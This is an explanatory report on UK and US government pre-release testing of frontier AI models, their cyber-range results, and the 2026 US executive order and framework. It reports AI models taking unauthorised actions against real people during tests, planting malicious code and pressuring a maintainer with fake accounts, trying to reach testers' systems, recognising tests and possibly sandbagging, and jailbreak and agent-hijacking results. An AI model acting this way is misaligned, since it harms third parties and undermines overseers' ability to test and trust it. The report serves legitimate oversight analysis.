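The December report also gives two different scores for o1 on the apprentice-level tasks, 46 per cent in one place and 36 per cent in another. The official summary used 36 per cent. With 13 tasks, five successes would be 38 per cent and six would be 46 per cent, so 36 per cent may be a mistake unless UK AISI averaged the results in some other way.

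### Telling the developer and the public

The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before each release. Their public summaries do not mention any changes either company made in response. For Sonnet, the institutes reported that testers could routinely bypass the version of the safeguards they tested.

By 2025, feedback had become a longer exchange. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes specialists working closely with developers to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. Testers sometimes have to persuade a developer that a weakness matters. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers thought two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker until researchers combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents.

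The public got the 2024 results later than the companies did. The institutes published their findings four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledged the joint test. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the model, mentioned the governments' evaluations but noted that they were "not included in this report".

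The two institutes have since continued to work together. For example, they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shortly after its release in July 2026 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But since the o1 report, all the evaluations of named models on NIST's list of the American institute's publications have been of Chinese models, whose developers have no confidentiality agreement to protect them. UK AISI still publishes some results for American models.

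### Classified testing and the TRAINS Taskforce

US AISI deliberately limited its published biology tests to ordinary laboratory skills, which might be useful to someone making a biological weapon. It acknowledged that the tests did not measure whether a model knew how to make one. UK AISI also tested both models in biology but withheld all of those results.

A government that wants to test weapons knowledge has to involve people with access to secrets. On 20 November 2024, the day after publishing the Sonnet results, US AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce for this purpose. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the original members:

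- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health.

The taskforce's members were to develop new tests together, carry out joint risk assessments and red-team models. Their subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the taskforce, chaired by CAISI, had participants from more than ten agencies.

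In the o1 evaluation, for example, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' attempts at the cyber challenges and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the challenges were and how the models might perform in real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology. All four organisations belonged to the taskforce, although US AISI did not describe their help as taskforce work.

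The taskforce also aims to distribute findings to partners in the national security agencies "for use in their mission space", according to NIST's slides. An agency could use a finding to defend its own networks or to judge how helpful a model would be for its own operations, and a developer may feel differently about the second use. The slides do not indicate whether the developer learns which agencies have received its results.

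The May 2026 agreements allow classified tests, but very little about them is public. The government has not published which models have gone through one, who ran it, where the model was during the test, or how the results affected a release. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing test questions about nuclear weapons would reveal what officials consider important. The number of models tested would be much less sensitive.

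Britain does not appear to have a public equivalent of TRAINS. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies working closely with UK AISI to monitor developments and address cyber threats, but not their part in testing a particular model.

### How better access changes the results

Time was the main constraint in 2024. The institutes said they had access for a "limited period" but did not give its length, and the faults in o1 forced them to spend part of it running their tests twice. UK AISI concluded that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities and that more time would have produced more useful results. A developer that delivers a faulty version late can therefore reduce what an evaluation finds without refusing anything. The 30-day access period in the 2026 executive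 order is a maximum, so it does not guarantee evaluators that much time.

Computing budgets have become more important as models have learned to work for longer. In 2024, US AISI let each model exchange up to 100 messages with the testing software per attempt at a cyber challenge. Halving the limit would have cut Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point, but o1 kept solving more challenges after the other models had levelled off. By 2026, a low limit could seriously distort an evaluation. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises research showing that higher limits change a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast AI seems to be improving. A government that has early access to a model but little money to run it may therefore underestimate how dangerous the model is.

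Removing safeguards makes tests of ability more reliable but puts more responsibility on the testers. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the cyber skills of Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet connection on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was then standard in the institute's cyber tests but no longer is. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported extensive work on security, sandboxing and monitoring since the incident. A company can reasonably want to see those protections before handing over a model without safeguards.

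Visible reasoning helps testers understand how a model got its score. Many models write out their thoughts before acting, and the Sonnet report describes this text as part of each step. The o1 report does not mention it when describing the same loop, and OpenAI did not show o1's full reasoning to ordinary users. Without the reasoning, testers can see that a model found a flag but may not know whether it solved the problem as intended. Models do look for shortcuts. The AI Security Institute described a model that was given an accidentally impossible task in a cyber evaluation and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems.

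A model's written reasoning may also become less useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in its pre-release tests, several of the properties that let people monitor a model had weakened. If that continues, testers who have only the written reasoning will learn less from it, and access to the model's internal activity will become more useful.

Testers also benefit from knowing how the developer trained a model, because the training data may have included the answers to a public test. UK AISI looked for signs of this in 2024 by comparing Sonnet's scores on public and private tasks. Sonnet scored slightly lower on the private tasks, as would be expected if it had seen answers to the public ones, but there were too few tasks to be sure. The developer could have searched the training data for the questions, while an outsider with only an interface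 has to infer from scores whether the model had seen them.

### When a model suspects a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability could look safer than it is by behaving well during a test and differently afterwards. It could also deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

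Models have become better at recognizing tests as their general abilities have grown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models. Suspicion alone does not make a result wrong, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would have.

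Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each test record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test seemed to have shaped a real choice. According to cheema, 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 records scored 6 or more, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

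The post fairly criticizes Anthropic, mainly for giving little or no estimate of how the model's choices changed. If awareness of being tested mostly makes a model more careful, a good result overstates its safety, but if it makes the model more reckless, a bad result may overstate the danger. A government tester would also struggle to repeat the measurement, because an ordinary interface does not show a model's internal activity.

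In the July 2026 incident, an example of apparent recklessness, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Researchers at UK AISI later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies.

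More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to build. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had put an AI agent in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent worked out who was operating it, identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this could probably recognise many tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think the situation isn't real. This is sensible because the model may be wrong, as Mythos 5 was. There is no equally simple rule for good behaviour. If a model suspects a test and behaves well, evaluators still have to find out whether it would do the same when it believes nobody is checking.

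## What have government evaluations found, and have they changed what developers do?

Government evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that the best AI models had become far better at breaking into computer networks, and that Chinese models were several months behind American ones. Developers have fixed some of the security flaws government testers reported to them. However, no developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of a test by CAISI or UK AISI.

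CAISI's public reports cover Chinese models that anyone can download, so most of the official results for new American models come from its British counterpart.

### CAISI's first report on DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

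The best American model beat V3.1, the most capable of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

DeepSeek's models did much worse on security. R1-0528, the most secure of them, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

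CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Those claims go well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, and the evaluators cautioned that their findings were preliminary and limited to the subjects they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

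Some of the main results are also hard to interpret. NIST's announcement gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, and "12 times more likely" could mean 12 per cent compared with 1 per cent, or 60 per cent compared with 5 per cent. The jailbreak figure matters more to a business that builds a chatbot on DeepSeek than to a determined criminal, who can download the model and retrain it to stop refusing.

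In 2025 CAISI identified one American model that cost an average of 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. But seven months later, DeepSeek's next major model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI published its evaluation of that model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 performed as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

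CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects. These are seven of them:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
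| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To turn these scores into a single measure, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, it estimates every model's ability, θ, and every task's difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

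*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rated each model's ability on a scale where every 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 13 times DeepSeek V4's. If a task's difficulty matched DeepSeek V4's ability, DeepSeek V4 would solve it half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent of the time.

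CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, so the eight-month lag is an average of very different gaps. DeepSeek V4 was far behind on cyber tasks, abstract reasoning and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. But it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests.

DeepSeek V4 did worst on tests that its developer had not reported. DeepSeek may have chosen flattering benchmarks, or the model may have seen answers to public tests during training. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, to guard against the charge that it had chosen them selectively. However, outsiders cannot rerun PortBench because CAISI keeps it private, and CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from only some of the tasks.

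British results offer a partial check on CAISI's figure. UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 on 70 cyber tasks and placed it level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was about five months older, according to the technology news site The Decoder. CAISI's figure also covered four other subjects, so the two results don't conflict. The two bodies used different sets of tasks to test GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and both found its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

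CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was also more balanced than its first report on DeepSeek. CAISI called the model's security "mixed". None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused to build working attacks on software when nobody stated a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

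For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, while the American models had their full public safeguards, including any filters around the models. This is a fair test of what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but it is less fair to Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI warned might give different results.

### Which American results become public

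CAISI could test these models without an agreement, and the AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. Its only full public reports on American models are still the two joint ones from 2024.

CAISI does publish some scores for American models, as comparisons in its reports on Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, includes results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and GLM-5.2 21 per cent. CAISI ran the American models with their outer safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not do.

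CAISI can therefore publish sensitive results about American models, at least when those results show the models' lead. Its reports show that American safeguards did better than Chinese ones on the same tests, but they don't disclose the flaws CAISI has privately reported to American companies. The reports are useful to a business choosing a model, as Senator Budd's office (2026) argued in June after reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing. But they are poor evidence of whether the voluntary agreements make American models safer.

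CAISI has also published research with American developers that does not single out one company's unreleased model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a paper that CAISI staff wrote with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several frontier developers. The paper used data from a public contest to attack AI agents.

### British tests on simulated networks

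UK AISI reports on American models by name. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. One of the institute's main measures is the "time horizon", the length of cyber task a model can finish reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the slower rate, the length would grow a little less than threefold in a year, and at the faster rate almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the revised trend. An estimate that nearly halves in three months is too unstable to predict the next year precisely, but the institute's errors had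 all been underestimates of the pace.

The time-horizon tasks test skills separately. The institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete, which would take a human expert around 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Other models soon completed the attack too.

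| Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
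| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would do at least this much better nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. The result on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, is better evidence of progress because, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* noted, no earlier model had completed it.

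Kimi K3's single success matters because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the model's weights, and once it did, no company could withdraw the model or monitor its use. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They also noted that The Last Ones was easier to attack than a real network because nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route through.

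### Zero Energy

UK AISI removed the last of those advantages in its next test. It spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network followed many of the usual recommendations for good security and had no deliberately planted way in.

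On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

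The conditions still favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face its safeguards, so the result is most relevant to someone who gets past them or steals the model. The absence of defenders in the test matters more for judging the danger to a real company. Fifteen hours is long enough for an alert security team to notice an intruder, but many companies don't have a team working overnight.

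The effect of the setup error is the hardest to judge. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed every time, the error alone cannot have made the network easy. But the Astra models might have succeeded less often from the starting point the institute intended.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do that only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network was probably higher. All 12 runs were against the same network, though, so they can't show how the model would do against others.

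Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April and says the institute expects to test other companies' models too. The institute will need a harder range to tell the next generation of models apart, because a test that a model passes every time cannot show how much better its successor is.

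The NCSC gave the quickest public response, urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). A government evaluation can therefore be useful even if the developer changes nothing, because potential victims can prepare.

### Tests of how models behave

In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That month's incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets, happened while the institute was running the same challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

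The institute then built a simulation of the problem and tested newer models in it. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. In these attacks, a model tampers with software that other people rely on.

OpenAI gave a more favourable account in its safety overview when it introduced the model that month, calling GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". Both findings may be correct, because a model can improve on most tests and get worse in one kind of situation. But a customer who read only OpenAI's overview would not have known about that decline. The institute published its result more than three weeks after OpenAI introduced the model.

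### What developers have changed

The best evidence that government testing changes products comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found and the companies had fixed. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers, and OpenAI's account covered its safeguards against biological misuse and the security of its products.

OpenAI's quick repair of the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent is the most convincing case of government testing changing what a developer did. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were harmless. The company would probably not have fixed them if the testers had not proved otherwise.

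The other changes are harder to assess because the evidence comes mainly from the companies and institutes involved. OpenAI presented the work as proof that voluntary collaboration produces "real-world security improvements". UK AISI published an account of its work with both companies on 13 September, within a day or so of OpenAI's. Nobody outside the partnership has published an assessment of how well the fixes worked. Neither the companies, which wanted to look responsible, nor the institutes, which wanted to look useful, had much reason to discuss advice that a developer had ignored.

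Less information is public for 2026. When NIST announced the new American agreements in May, it wrote that they were "driving voluntary product improvements" but did not name any.

According to OpenAI's documents, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited the improvement to new training techniques, and said it had earlier strengthened its defences against jailbreaks that it found through intensive automated red-teaming.

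Government research may have contributed indirectly to the improvement in OpenAI's model. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for generating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. OpenAI could have learned from that work or developed similar methods itself, and the improvement would look the same in either case.

After the July incident, OpenAI also acknowledged that UK AISI and Irregular, a private security company that tests AI models, had both reported its models going beyond their intended testing boundaries. It then promised to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to agree on safer ways of running high-risk tests, according to the Pakistani newspaper The News. The promise concerned how models are tested and was not a change to a model. The best-documented changes after the incident were those UK AISI made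 to its own security.

The incident happened on 28 July, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. That probably left too little time to retrain the model, which may be why the institute saw the same kind of behaviour again. A better test of OpenAI's response would be whether later models behave this way less often.

### Whether a test has delayed a release

OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra while it added protections, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported. The reported reason was OpenAI's own rating of the model as "Critical" for cyber risk under its safety framework, the first time any model had reached that level. UK AISI publicly supported that rating three months later, with the Zero Energy results.

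Anthropic likewise limited Mythos Preview to selected security researchers when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. UK AISI published its evaluation afterwards. The institute may have given Anthropic its results earlier and influenced the decision to limit access, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The timing of GPT-6.2 Astra's release suggests that a worrying test result does not by itself stop a launch. UK AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and the model beat the hardest network the British government had built. OpenAI launched it within about a week. But OpenAI already considered the model a critical cyber risk and planned to release it with safeguards, so the result may have confirmed what the company expected. A week would also have been too short to do much more than adjust filters and monitoring.

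Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without a UK test first, which is fairly direct evidence that the company did not consider the institute's testing a condition of release.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

It is hard to know what a developer would have done without a government test, because governments are never the only testers. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of Irregular's easy challenges on real software and hardware, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. OpenAI's own tests also showed an improvement. If the company strengthened its safeguards after seeing several sets of alarming results, nobody could say how much any one set had influenced the decision.

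Developers also change many things at once. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed its training data, training methods, rules for high-risk users and monitoring. Even a perfect comparison of the two models would not show which change came from a government report.

Companies choose which fixes to describe, so testing looks more effective than it is. If a developer received a warning and ignored it, the public would probably never find out, because the findings are confidential. But testing may also have benefits that leave no record, since a company that expects skilled government testers to attack its model next month has a reason to fix the obvious problems first. The testers would then find little, and their work would look unnecessary.

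Testers could avoid some of this uncertainty by repeating the same attack after a fix and publishing its success rate before and after, without describing the attack. They could also publish how many problems they reported to each company and how many the company fixed. British MPs asked for something similar in 2024.

Software companies already have a system for handling such reports. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to act, and then publishes. In September 2025 UK AISI and the NCSC explored how far that approach could work for AI safeguards. It fits AI less well because a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a slightly different one, whereas companies can often repair a software flaw completely.

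## What did the US government add to the agreements in 2026?

In 2026 the White House added two more voluntary arrangements to the Commerce Department's testing agreements. The first gives national security agencies an early look at models that are unusually good at hacking. President Trump ordered it in June, and officials finished its rules in August but did not publish them. In the second, signed in September, six companies promised internal safety controls and outside audits. Neither replaced the agreements that CAISI had extended to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, so several groups of officials may now be interested in the same model.

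### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The process began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking skills, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

Most of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns defending computers against such models. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen government networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where the government and AI companies would coordinate their searches for software flaws and distribute the fixes.

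Section 3, which deals with unreleased models, gave three departments 60 days to build a secret benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

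The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes a threshold, which is also secret, becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and officials in the Department of War. It is unclear from the wording whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models have passed it, or both.

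The Commerce Department has only a consulting role. The three departments had to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, while they designed the benchmark and the framework. But the order does not list Commerce among those the NSA director consults about a determination, and it does not mention CAISI. Four weeks before the order, Commerce had presented CAISI's agreements as the government's way of testing frontier models for national security risks.

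The secret threshold makes planning harder for developers than the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 order did. Before training a model, a company can estimate how much computing it will use, but it cannot know how well the model will hack until the model exists. Even then, the company needs officials to tell it where the threshold is. The new order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

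Testing what a model can do is still a better guide to danger than counting the operations used to train it. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that companies can structure their training to stay under a computing limit, that better algorithms get more from the same computing, and that cheap additional training can change what a model can do without exceeding the limit. De Mooy suggests using a public numerical threshold to tell developers when to expect a review and keeping the detailed tests classified.

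Under the framework, a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early so they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

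The framework also had to include rules to protect the company's secrets while the government had the model, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks.

Section 3 of the order ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause was a limited concession. As Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a new law or an existing legal power, which the order does not invoke. The clause also applies only to Section 3. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to take two Anthropic models off the market.

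Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. A developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would therefore need a different legal basis to challenge the decision.

### What the 30 days lead up to

Under the order, the 30 days come before the model goes to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public gets it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes this correctly, but news reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that the government could vet the most advanced systems "for up to a month before their public release".

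The order does not specify how long trusted partners have a covered model before its public launch, so the launch could come much more than 30 days after the government first gets access, even if the government uses no more than its allotted time. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, government testers could have it from 1 September, and the developer might not sell it to everyone until November or later.

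The order sets no minimum either, so a single day of access would comply. It also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for choosing the partners, and delays at those stages could hold up a launch without using any of the 30 days. De Mooy adds that nobody has defined when the period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. She proposes letting the developer release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it.

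The sequence also matters to UK AISI, which has often tested American models before release. If the British institute counts as a trusted partner, American agencies are still expected to see a covered model first under the order. If it does not, a developer may be unsure whether it can share the model with the institute at all. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and the British government did not reply to Axios' questions. Two months later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved.

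### The draft with 90 days

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but postponed the ceremony hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already preparing to fly to Washington. CyberScoop reported that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that it could harm American companies in their competition with China. Politico obtained the seven-page draft and published it the next day, according to PPC Land (2026).

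Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reported that the draft would have let companies give the government access for up to 90 days before wider release. Trump called the draft a "blocker", but Tech Policy Press noted that it was voluntary. Less than two weeks later, he signed a new version without a ceremony. The main change was a shorter access period.

It is unclear whether the end point also changed. "Wider release" could mean release to the public, or it could loosely describe the same release to trusted partners named in the final order.

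The difference between a 90-day and a 30-day review matters a lot to developers. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after unveiling GPT-6 Astra, so a full 90-day review of the newer model would have had to start before the older one came out. But a 30-day review gives testers less time to go beyond the tests they have already prepared.

The White House also promised to use the process sparingly. In a social media post that Fortune quoted, it wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that doing so would be government overreach. That promise is hard to check because the threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot work out how many models it covers.

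### What participation might cost a company

The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to work more closely with security agencies, but also to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models and what their own red-teaming found. It warns that collecting these details in federal systems could attract hackers. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work.

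Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", so the agencies that test a model for dangers may also become its customers.

### The August 2026 framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials then briefed a larger group of companies on 4 August. Semafor reported that even the leading companies had not seen the framework's details before that meeting.

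*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. There is no public list of participants and the meeting was at staff level, so "agreed" could mean anything from a formal promise to a lack of objections in the room.

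What outsiders know about the contents comes mainly from people who attended the briefings.

| Subject | What people briefed on it described | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What counts as state of the art or a national security risk |
| Open models | Excluded, with no restrictions once released | Whether officials will add them later |
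| Version for testing | As close to launch-ready as possible | How much the developer may change afterwards |
| Reviewers | Officials from across the administration | Which agencies, and who leads |
| Security | A high-security environment with detailed access logs | Whose employees face limits on using the model |
| Trusted partners | Early access for selected organisations | Who they are and how officials choose them |

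Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported a definition of a covered model that appears to be broader than the one in the order. The order's benchmark covers only cyber skills, while "national security risks" in the reported definition might include help with biological weapons. That September, a person familiar with the discussions summarized the definition more bluntly as "you know what I mean" (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

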